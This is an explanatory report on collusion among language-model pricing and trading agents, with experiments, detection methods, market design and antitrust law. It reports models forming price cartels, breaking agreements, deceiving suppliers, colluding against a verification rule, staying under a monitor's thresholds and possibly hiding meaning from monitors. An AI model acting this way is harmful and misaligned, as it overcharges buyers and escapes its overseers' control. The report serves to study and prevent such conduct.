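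Language models can set prices without this long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had them play the same kind of game, a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete by choosing prices. The models charged more than the competitive price although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in the prompt affected the size of the markup. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises the evidence on why. The agents' written plans showed reluctance to cut prices for fear of retaliation, and when prices did fall, the agents' next moves looked like punishment.

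Even small models can learn to collude. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion between agents using a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. The agents started out believing that prices should be near the competitive level, but learned to collude over 300 rounds. Adding random noise to the market, which should make cheating harder to spot, made collusion slightly worse, if it had any effect.

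Sellers can also collude by dividing the market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several products to sell. Without communicating, the firms came to concentrate on different products. If A came to specialize in German contracts and B in French ones in the same way, each would compete only with C. An operator comparing A's bids with B's would see nothing suspicious, because the two would no longer bid on the same contracts.

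### Agents that can talk to each other

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when sellers can message each other. Five buyers and five sellers, all based on GPT-4.1, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, and the researchers took the midpoint, 90, as the competitive price. They ran ten sessions with messages between sellers and ten without. In a further set, sellers could message each other and also received a note from their "CEO".

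| Sellers' situation | Average sale price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages and the CEO's note | 96.26 | 378 |

When the sellers could exchange messages, they coordinated more in their written reasoning, asked for higher prices, and converged on similar asking prices. But the average sale price was still about the competitive price, and the sellers earned less. Based on these figures, they appear to have sold only about 40 of a possible 150 lots per session, compared with about 80 without messages. The margins of error are wide, so neither the rise in price nor the fall in profit is certain. If the fall is real, the sellers hurt themselves as well as the buyers, because each unsold lot wasted a gain of 20.

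In August 2026, Anthropic described a simpler pricing game it had run with three to eight agents. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market into niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. The agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board that listed those prices, and Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Identical prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because identical sellers that compete hard will also end up charging the same price, just above 10. A better test is how far above 10 the shared price stays while any one seller could gain by cutting it.

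A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes auctions with three buyers, three sellers and a messaging channel. Every model tested used the channel to agree on price floors. So agents readily make agreements when they can talk, but the double auctions show that they don't necessarily profit from them.

### What the agents are told to want

In a note to sellers in the double auctions, the CEO threatened to decommission them if they didn't keep healthy margins, and said that management was scoring them on the average price of their completed trades. The average price rose to 96.26. But refusing a low-priced sale doesn't hurt a seller's score under this measure, so a seller acting alone would have had the same reason to hold out. Some of what Agrawal and colleagues measured as stronger collusion may therefore have been sellers individually pursuing a badly chosen target.

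The same difficulty arises in the business simulations run by Andon Labs, the evaluation company that helped set up Anthropic's shop. In *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In an "arena" version, several agents compete at the same location and can write to one another. Each agent is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance.

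Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in the arena. It told one rival that it was already coordinating with another, and proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, as Inc. reported. In a game that summer, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). All three were paying $1.50 a bottle. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance at its rivals' customers, which is the temptation in step 2 of the derivation. Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

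Collusion varies from one model release to the next, without a clear trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released in May, still took part in price cartels, but less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published in June, reports that Claude Fable 5 behaved worse. It was the only model to initiate price collusion when competing against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs in the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8.

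Then in September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four arena games without colluding, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). All three still deceived their suppliers, so they had not become scrupulous in general. Four games is also a very small sample, and it can't show how these models would respond if a rival more inclined to collude, such as Fable 5, proposed it.

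### How many sellers there are, and how alike

Most of these experiments used a few similar agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether collusion survives when the agents differ. The sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1 and saw their own prices, sales and profits, but not the formula that turned prices into sales. The researchers set each agent's patience by specifying in the prompt the period over which it should maximise profit. The table shows how far prices ended up above the competitive level.

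| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two agents, one with much less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
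| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The first few rows fit the theory. An impatient seller has more reason to undercut, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably detect a cut or punish it. Q-learning programs and language models never reached lasting collusion with each other within 1,000 rounds, apparently because the Q-learning programs couldn't interpret the pricing patterns the language models used to try to establish cooperation.

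Models of different sizes still colluded, though they took longer to start. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. An operator therefore can't assume that every kind of variety among agents will protect buyers.

The figure for three sellers is odd, because more competitors should make collusion harder. Part of the reason may be that three sellers have a lower competitive price, so the same high price is a bigger increase. Three sellers took longer than two to settle, and with five, collusion didn't take hold before the experiment ended.

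Yet in Anthropic's game, which had up to eight agents, the agents agreed on minimum prices within three rounds when they had a private channel. The formula helps explain the difference. Moving from three sellers to five raises the necessary patience only from 0.67 to 0.8, which a patient agent easily meets. Five sellers who don't communicate probably have more difficulty finding a common price by trial and error, whereas with a private channel they can settle on one with a single message.

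Evidence from real markets also suggests that similarity matters. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and others, who found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. But similar agents can also fail together. In another of Anthropic's games, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by betraying the others, but all do better if they cooperate. The agents could talk, and they all settled on the same strategy, which made them betray one another at the same moment and lowered everyone's score.

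Mixing models had no clear effect on prices or profits in the double auctions. Agrawal and colleagues found average sale prices of 91.4 when all the sellers were GPT-4.1, 88.6 when all were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 89.4 when the group included both. Mixed groups earned the highest total profit, but the margins of error overlap for both prices and profits.

### What the agents remember

A seller needs some memory to punish a rival for an earlier price cut. Memory may also keep agents colluding after they no longer have a reason to. Cahyono tested this in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) with pairs of agents that checked each other's code.

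A rule allowed each agent in a pair to accept the other's work only after reading the complete log of how it was done. The log was always too long for the messages the agents could exchange, so following the rule meant rejecting everything. But the agents earned points for judging correctly whether the work was right, and accepting it usually earned more. Cahyono counted a pair as colluding when both agents accepted despite the rule. Once a pair had done this twice, the experiment saved its history and resumed from there with one thing changed. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

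| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The agents learn that the reward has ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| The reward ends and both lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh one. When the reward had ended, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but its partner still did so in 56–99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with Gemini. When both agents were fresh, it formed in only 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. DeepSeek pairs colluded every time, whether one or both agents were fresh. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was built on a different model.

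Q-learning programs, by contrast, stop colluding when paired with a new rival, because each has learned to play against one particular opponent. A language model seems to learn something more general, in this case that a summary is good enough evidence.

This task is very different from a price cartel, since no customer paid more and the agents were usually right about the code they accepted. But if sellers behave in the same way, an operator that replaces B's agent in a cartel and leaves A's memory intact may soon find A colluding with the replacement.

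### High prices that nobody defends

When prices are above the competitive level, it is harder to tell whether collusion caused them if the traders are language models than if they are people. People in simple markets tend to reach the competitive price when they don't collude, but language models often miss it even without colluding.

In the double auctions run by Struski and colleagues, the competitive price was 2.00 and the agents had no channel for private messages. Prices in markets of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents averaged between 2.18 and 2.26 in the last four of five rounds. Under the same rules, prices in markets of GPT-5.4 agents were below 2.00 in three of the five rounds. If the study had tested only the Gemini sellers, their prices might well have been mistaken for tacit collusion.

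Agrawal and colleagues treat one-cent price changes as a possible signal between sellers who want to cooperate, but in Struski and colleagues' markets, GPT-5.4's one-cent steps look more like stubborn haggling. Cahyono also had trouble telling collusion from other behavior when trying to study persistence in a pricing game and a double auction. The new agents didn't price competitively to begin with, so an agent that kept its price high might have been colluding or just pricing as it had before.

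Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, propose a test that measures reactions instead of prices. They copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compare the rival's next price in the copy with that in the original. Both versions use the same random numbers, so apart from small technical differences, only the cut can explain a change.

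Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the test forces one of them down to 1.63 in the copy. A rival that fully matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the copy's next round, but still 1.81 in the original. Even without collusion, a seller that maximises only its current profit would match 29–44% of the cut. Tran and Yu count a reaction as punishment if it is stronger than this and the cut doesn't pay.

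| Sellers | Profit (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | Share of the cut that the rival follows | Punishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 0.86 | 130% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.27 | 101% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.18 | 23% | No |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.21 | 9% | No |
| Small Qwen model, trained against a rival that copies its last price | 0.96 | 0% | No |
| The same model, trained against a rival that undercuts | 0.96 | 100% | Yes, in 4 of 9 training runs |

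Of nine language-model sellers given only a prompt, GPT-5.2 was the only one that punished rivals, and just two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Qwen3-8B charged more than a monopolist would and earned less than it would have under competition. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, which changed only the units, it charged roughly the monopoly price. It was probably following a rule of thumb tied to the numbers in its prompt.

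The test also casts doubt on some of the earlier evidence. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so an agent's stated fear of retaliation doesn't prove that its rival would retaliate. But GPT-5.2, among the most capable of the models that set prices in these tests, did punish under the prompts that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had used, so weaker models' failure to punish may be weak evidence about stronger ones.

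The last two rows of the table show why prices and profits alone can't establish whether agents are colluding. Both versions of the small Qwen model earn nearly the full monopoly profit when paired with their own copies. The first has learned to keep its price high whatever its rival charges, so a seller that undercuts it will profit. The second matches a rival's price cut, but this only weakly deters undercutting, because in a further test cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

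Whether the first pair is colluding depends on the definition. Keppo and colleagues count stable prices above the competitive level as collusion, arguing that high prices harm buyers whatever the reasoning behind them. Tran and Yu use the word only for high prices that somebody enforces. A firm that pays 70 instead of 55 loses the same amount under either definition.

The reason A and B charge the high price affects how long it is likely to last. If they charge 70 out of habit, a new provider can offer 60 and win the work, and neither of them will respond. If they punish price cuts, the new provider has to expect a price war and may decide not to enter. An outside observer can't tell the two markets apart until somebody cuts a price.

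## Preventing, detecting and punishing collusion

The operator can limit what A and B gain from charging 70 without knowing why they charge it. If the firm refuses to pay more than 60, a ring that would have collected 70 collects only 60, and its extra profit falls from 15 to 5. But C won't work for 60, so when A and B are both busy, nobody does the translation and a gain of 30 is lost.

The operator also has to keep the ring from influencing the maximum price. If the operator resets the maximum every month to 10% above the latest price, a ring that always charges the maximum will raise it from 60 to 66 and then to 72.6. After two months, it no longer restrains A and B. It is safer to base the maximum on bids from before the suspected collusion or on quotes from outside the marketplace.

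### What the other choices cost

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) collects the tools regulators use against human cartels and describes how each might apply to AI agents. The table combines the paper's suggestions on market design with the choices from earlier sections.

| Choice | How it hinders a ring | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First-price rule | B can profit by breaking the agreement | Honest providers have to guess what rivals will bid |
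| Sealed bids | A can't see B's price cut in time to answer it | Providers must trust the operator |
| Late or partial results | A price cut stays hidden for longer | Newcomers don't know what to charge |
| Hidden names | A can't tell whom to punish | Reputation is useless unless buyers still see the names |
| More sellers | It takes more of them to hold the price up | The operator has more providers to vet |
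| Varied models | Agents may not settle on the same price | A limit on any one model can shut out the best provider |
| Less memory, fewer messages | Agents can't recall or discuss a deal | Agents also lose useful experience and can't form teams |

Delaying results does less to prevent collusion than one might expect. Suppose the operator publishes each day's prices 30 days late, and the sellers' principals, like the one in the previous section, value money a year from now at 90% of money today. By the same formula, high prices could still last among as many as 116 sellers. It would take a full year's delay to bring that number down to ten. A seller can also notice that its orders have stopped without seeing published results. The delay helps mostly because the seller may not know whether a rival undercut it or demand fell and, if the operator also hides names, won't know which rival to punish.

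New sellers can disrupt collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile market, where three operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. The three then launched their own low-cost brands. An AI newcomer may be less disruptive if it learns the established practice from its rivals, as some replacement agents did in Cahyono's experiment.

If the operator closes the chat channel, agents can still signal in other ways, such as through the timing of bids or the last digit of a price. The operator can round all bids to whole units to remove signals hidden in the pennies. A seller then has to cut its price by a full unit to undercut a rival, so rounding also makes honest competition slightly more expensive.

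### Published prices help auditors and colluders

If the operator publishes every price, the firm can discover that it paid 70 for work that used to cost 55. A can also see immediately when B breaks their agreement.

Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission dealt with container shipping lines that had been publicly announcing future price increases. The announcements let each line see whether the others would follow. The Commission didn't fine the lines, but it made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions.

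A marketplace can give auditors, buyers and sellers different information. Auditors receive every bid immediately, including the losing ones, because signs of a ring often appear first in the losing bids. Someone who sees only the winner's name can't see B's move from 55 to 70. Buyers see the offers made to them, and sellers see only averages, some weeks later.

Outsiders then have to trust the operator and the auditor. The operator can reduce this need by publishing a digital fingerprint of each bid immediately and the amount a year later, so anyone can check that it hasn't rewritten its records in the meantime.

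### Fines against a written ban

Telling agents not to collude would be much simpler. *Institutional AI* compared such a ban with a system of automatic penalties. In its Cournot markets, two firms run by language models decided in each round how much of two products to make, and the price of each product fell as the firms together made more of it. The firms could collude by taking one product each.

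The researchers ran the market without rules, with a prompt that forbade collusion and market division, and with what they call a governance graph. This is a public list of the standings a firm can have, the evidence that moves it from one to another, and the consequences. It worked like this:

1. After each round, an ordinary program looked for four signs of collusion: the firms changed output in the same direction, their outputs stayed unusually similar, one firm dominated a product, or a firm made almost nothing but one product.
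2. Evidence of collusion could move a firm from good standing to a warning, then to fines, and finally to a suspension of several rounds.
3. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
4. A firm whose market became less divided again earned credits that reduced its fines. Both firms read notices about their standing in every round.

Each column of the table covers 90 runs with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, paired with themselves and with one another.

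| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (a score of 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Firms' average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini's average score rose under it, from 2.93 to 3.60. The graph lowered the score in all six pairings. Mixing models didn't help, since the highest score without rules came from a mixed pair, GPT-5 Mini with Gemini.

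The graph was less successful than the scores suggest. The collusion score measures how much each firm specialises and dominates a product, and the program watched for the same two things. Some firms may have learned to stay below the program's thresholds without competing much harder. The fall in profit doesn't show whether they did, because it includes the fines. The program also issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, so reading the rules wasn't enough to make the agents comply.

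### Ending collusion that has already begun

For the pairs that accepted each other's code without the complete log, Cahyono also tried milder remedies than wiping both agents' memory. The table shows how often both agents still accepted. The reward continued in the first three rows and had stopped in the last two.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
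| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Agents lose their past chat | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Agents lose the reasons recorded for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |

The penalty was 10 points, the same amount an agent earned for recognizing correct work. When the work was correct, the penalty therefore cancelled the gain from breaking the rule but left the agent no worse off. A larger penalty might have worked better. A clear explanation of the penalty helped with only one of the three models, and deleting part of the memory was just as unreliable.

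The most effective measure was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono removed the limit on message length so that agents could send complete logs, then planted faulty work. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases, about as rarely as agents with no memory.

This wasn't a price cartel, but an operator could still ask why honest conduct puts its sellers at a disadvantage. If a principal scores its agent on the average price of its sales, for example, changing that measure may help more than replacing the agent. An operator can't wipe the memory of somebody else's agent anyway. It can require the principal to do so before readmitting the agent, but the principal would also lose useful records, such as which clients pay late, and might secretly keep them.

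### Listening to private channels

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were supposed to work as a team, for example by dividing up software tasks or moving patients between hospitals. The researchers gave two members of each team a private channel and measured whether the pair did better at the others' expense. A language model also rated the messages for signs of collusion.

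When the pair had ordinary instructions, it gained an advantage with 11 of 19 models, but the rating of its messages rose by a point or more with only two. Chance alone would give the pair an advantage with about half the models, so the 11 may not be evidence of hidden collusion. When the instructions told the pair to put itself first, it gained an advantage with 15 of the 19 models, and its messages revealed collusion with 15. Agents also sometimes planned to collude but didn't, so messages alone can suggest collusion that didn't happen or miss collusion that did.

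In another test with GPT-5.4-Mini agents instructed to favour themselves, a monitor read the private channel and reported any coalition on the team's public board. The pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42, though this estimate is imprecise and the true reduction could be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.1.

The monitor was told to flag any private agreement, harmful or not, about who would take which task. In a marketplace, it would flag the translator, checker and data provider for planning their joint bid. Agents that expect a monitor may also hide their meaning in innocent-looking messages. Operators may want to read agents' stated reasoning as well, but nobody has shown that this is enough to catch collusion.

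### Finding collusion in the bids

An operator without access to the agents' messages still has their bids, and there are several ways to examine them.

**The operator can compare the price with a competitive benchmark.** If the price of jobs like the firm's has risen from 55 to 70, the operator should check whether suppliers' costs have risen too. The benchmark is hardest to find in a new market. Language models also often miss the competitive price without colluding, so a high price doesn't prove collusion.

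**Patterns in who wins can suggest collusion.** If three equally good providers won jobs at random, the chance of their winning twelve in strict rotation would be about 1 in 89,000. But a provider that has just won may be too busy to bid on the next two jobs, which would produce the same rotation without collusion, so the operator has to check which providers were free to bid on each job. Idowu and colleagues cite studies in which machine learning used such patterns to separate rigged public tenders from competitive ones, in some cases when only some of the bidders colluded.

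**Testing the response to a price cut.** Tran and Yu's test requires copies of the agents. In a live market, the operator could instead pay one seller a rebate to charge 10% less on randomly chosen days, then compare rivals' prices after those days with their prices after other days. As in the original test, only an unusually strong response suggests that rivals are punishing the cut.

**An operator can test for collusion by rerunning the market with one agent replaced.** If B bids 70 against A and 55 against a newcomer, its price depended on A. If B still bids 70, that doesn't rule out collusion, because Cahyono's colluders often kept their habits when given a new partner. A more informative test is to give B's agent the same job twice, once with its memory and once without. If it bids 70 only with its memory, something in its history caused the high price. The operator can require access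 for these tests when it admits a provider.

### When honest agents bid alike

Suppose 1,000 pairs of providers regularly bid against each other, and ten of the pairs collude. A screen flags pairs whose bids rise and fall together, and it catches nine of the ten. It also flags 5% of honest pairs whose agents use different models. The rate is 30% for honest pairs whose agents use the same model, because the two agents react to the same job in the same way.

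If the members of every honest pair used different models, the screen would flag about 50 honest pairs, and nearly one flag in six would be correct. If 400 of the honest pairs shared a model, it would flag about 150 honest pairs, and one flag in 18 would be correct. An operator that fined everyone flagged would mostly punish honest customers of a popular model.

The operator can correct for this by giving a fresh copy of the shared model the same job, first with A's cost and then with B's, to see what it would have bid anyway. Suppose the copy bids 45 and 62. If A and B also bid about 45 and 62, and their bids follow the copy's on longer jobs too, the shared model explains the similarity. If B instead bids 75 whenever A wants the job, the shared model doesn't explain B's bids. The operator needs estimates of both costs for this test, perhaps from older bids.

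This correction misses collusion that comes from the model itself. If the model tends to keep prices high and punish price cuts, the fresh copy will do the same, and subtracting its bids will remove the evidence of collusion from the data. The operator still has to compare the overall price level with a benchmark that doesn't come from the model.

### Setting the penalty

The rule for deposits against overclaiming also works for collusion. If A and B together gain 15 per job by colluding and the operator catches them one time in ten, they must together forfeit at least 150 each time they are caught to offset that gain.

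False alarms raise the required forfeit, as they did for audits. If the operator also penalises honest pairs on 2% of jobs, the forfeit rises to 15 / (0.10 − 0.02) = 187.5, and an honest A and B together lose 3.75 per job on average. Idowu and colleagues therefore suggest closer scrutiny when the evidence is weak, restricted communication when it is moderate, and penalties only when it is strong. The penalty should also come out of the principal's deposit, because a developer can change a banned agent slightly and bring it back under a new version number.

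Competition authorities catch many cartels by rewarding the first member to confess. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

Idowu and colleagues describe a way to deter collusion among pricing agents, proposed by Banerjee in 2023. The operator guarantees the income of the first seller to cut its price if the others retaliate. Suppose five sellers share a profit of 30 per round, so each gets 6. A seller that undercuts the others takes nearly 30 once, then nothing after they retaliate. If the operator promises it 6 in every later round, retaliation no longer costs it anything, so it should cut its price. In theory the operator never has to pay, because the sellers foresee the price cut and compete from the start.

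In practice, sellers might take turns colluding and collecting the guarantee. Rewards for reporting others also invite false accusations. An agent that learned to charge high prices by trial and error may have nothing to report, because it has no record of an agreement.

### When the law calls it collusion

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids such agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, but without reaching an agreement. Neither provision forbids a firm from setting a high price on its own, or from watching its rivals' prices and responding to them.

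Using software to carry out a collusive agreement is no defence. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* describes a 2016 British case against two sellers of celebrity posters on Amazon. They had agreed not to undercut each other and set their repricing software to follow the agreement. When the software failed to do so, employees complained to each other by email, leaving a written record of the deal.

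Cases are harder when competitors use the same pricing tool and never talk to one another. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy if the tool's provider, the hub, coordinates the prices of its customers, the spokes. According to Foley & Lardner's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel Casinos* (2026), the trial court dismissed the case against the casinos because it saw no "rim", an agreement among the spokes to set their prices through the hub.

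The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on 29 July 2026 in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the reversal to allegations that the casinos fed current, private data on prices and occupancy into software from a company called Cendyn, knew that their competitors did the same, and largely followed the software's recommendations. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*. In that case, the software relied largely on public data and the hotels were free to ignore it, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust And AI*. Both courts decided only whether a complaint could go forward, not whether anyone had fixed prices.

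Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that a claim can survive only if the software drew its recommendations from a pool of competitors' private data. If A and B knowingly rent bidding agents from a vendor that uses A's cost of 40 to choose B's bid, a claim against them could survive. If they only use the same general-purpose language model, and it has no access to either's costs, they look more like the Las Vegas hotels.

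### Settlements, statutes and regulators

The US Department of Justice argues that pooling private data in a shared pricing algorithm can be illegal "per se", meaning that nobody has to prove it raised prices, even if the algorithm only recommends a price. Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026) reports that the acting head of the department's criminal antitrust enforcement has warned of prosecutions, but so far the department has used civil cases. A judgment agreed in November 2025 bars RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, from using real-time, granular pricing data. In September 2026, the department proposed a settlement that would stop the landlord Pinnacle from using algorithms that draw on other landlords' sensitive data.

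Some states have gone further. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, forbids using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing anyone to adopt the prices it recommends. The law covers algorithms that use competitors' data, even if the data is public. It also makes it easier to bring a case, because the complaint doesn't have to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. New York has passed a law on rental pricing, which faces a legal challenge, and Seattle and San Francisco have banned such algorithms in housing, according to Goodwin's *Regulators Consider A New Theory On Algorithmic Coordination*.

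In *Eturas*, the leading EU case, Lithuanian travel agencies sold through a shared booking platform that automatically capped the discounts they could offer. As Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* explains, the EU's highest court held in 2016 that agencies could be liable if they knew of the cap and accepted it, even without a formal agreement. Under this reasoning, if a marketplace operator tells sellers that none may go below 60, every seller could become part of a cartel by accepting the rule.

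Regulators have begun to address AI agents directly. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses the term "agentic collusion" for interactions between competitors' agents that weaken competition. It also warns that algorithms make tacit coordination easier when they respond predictably to market events, according to Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices*.

### Does the law reach too little or too far?

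A's and B's agents could come from different vendors, exchange no messages and pool no data, and still keep the price at 70 by punishing each other's price cuts. The firm would lose 15 per job, as it would to an ordinary ring, but there would be no agreement to prosecute. Mondaq's article on evidence avoidance calls this a fundamental challenge to competition law. An abstract published by PYMNTS says that agents bargaining in private may also leave no record for an authority to examine.

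Defenders of shared tools make the opposite complaint. Arman Oruc, a partner at Goodwin, argues that the problem is worst when a product is very good, because every competitor then has an innocent reason to buy it. He says none of the companies in these cases made its use of the software conditional on its rivals using it too.

Both complaints can be right, because they concern different cases. A rule against pooling private data gives companies like Oruc's clients something they can check before buying a tool, but it doesn't cover A's and B's separate agents. A ban on high prices would cover them, but courts would have to know the competitive price, and they would also punish sellers like Qwen3-8B, which overcharged because of a clumsy rule of thumb and earned less as a result. A duty to test and supervise pricing agents seems more workable than either, although a company could meet it and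 still end up with an agent that colludes.

### Who would answer for it

| | When it is most exposed |
|---|---|
| Principal | Its agent joins an agreement, or it knowingly feeds private data to a tool its rivals also use |
| Vendor or developer | Its tool pools clients' private data or coordinates their prices |
| Operator | It shows sellers one another's private bids, or sets a minimum price that they accept |

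When an agent colludes, its principal is the party most likely to be held responsible. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, lawyers at Linklaters, write that a company can't escape liability on the grounds that an algorithm made the decision, and they expect regulators to ask whether the company could have foreseen or prevented the result. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. Pinsent Masons note that this applies even when someone else supplied the agent. The guidance concerns consumer law, but it shows how the regulator assigns responsibility.

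Vendors can also face lawsuits and investigations. RealPage and Cendyn were both defendants, and TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* reports that in March 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into Hilton, IHG, Marriott and CoStar, which runs the tool through which the hotels allegedly shared data. A developer whose general-purpose model is used in a cartel is much less able to notice the collusion, and none of these cases tests whether a developer would be liable for collusion it didn't know about.

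An operator has to keep bids to spot collusion, but it becomes a hub for collusion if it passes them on to the sellers. Giving sellers only delayed averages therefore reduces both the risk of collusion and the operator's legal risk. Contracts can settle who reimburses whom, but a small provider may be unable to pay. In Britain, fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and buyers may also claim damages, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026).

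## Testing the whole market before it opens

An operator can test every agent separately and still open a market that fails. Suppose 100 firms each need a translation this morning, and provider A has time for only ten. Every buyer agent correctly finds that A is the cheapest and hires it. Each agent would pass a test on its own, but 90 firms are waiting for a provider that can't serve them, while providers B and C have no work.

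Sellers' agents can fail in a similar way. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents. All five models they tested tried to promise the same item to several buyers, even when instructed to trade honestly. Someone who read only one of those conversations could mistake it for a normal sale. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), Anderson argues more generally that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its individual members.

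### When copies act alike

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a software branch the same name, which did little harm. Identical choices matter more when the agents share a scarce resource. In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117.

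Similar agents also make prices less reliable. Suppose 100 buyer agents each misjudge the value of a job by about 10. If their errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel, and the average estimate is off by only about 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 7, and adding more agents hardly helps:

variance of the average error = correlation × variance of one agent's error + (1 − correlation) × variance of one agent's error / number of agents

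Only the second term shrinks as the number of agents grows. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of their trading that didn't respond to mispricing. About half the variance in that part would remain no matter how many such models traded. More capable models acted more alike, but sharing a developer made no significant difference to how alike they acted. With only seven models, this is weak evidence that the developer doesn't matter.

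Acting alike can also help. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, AI traders with accurate information kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. But when every agent read the same false commentary, the price error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. (The commentary also told agents to trade on the false value, so the experiment partly measured obedience.)

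Mixing models doesn't always solve the problem. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that a variety of models reduced overload when resources were plentiful but increased it when they were scarce. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three recent models trade, then simulated hundreds of agents that traded the same way. All three models sold everything after one fake headline. With 200 agents, the headline crashed the market in 93% of runs when the agents were all based on one model and in 92% when all three models were mixed. With 400 agents, it crashed the market in every run either way.

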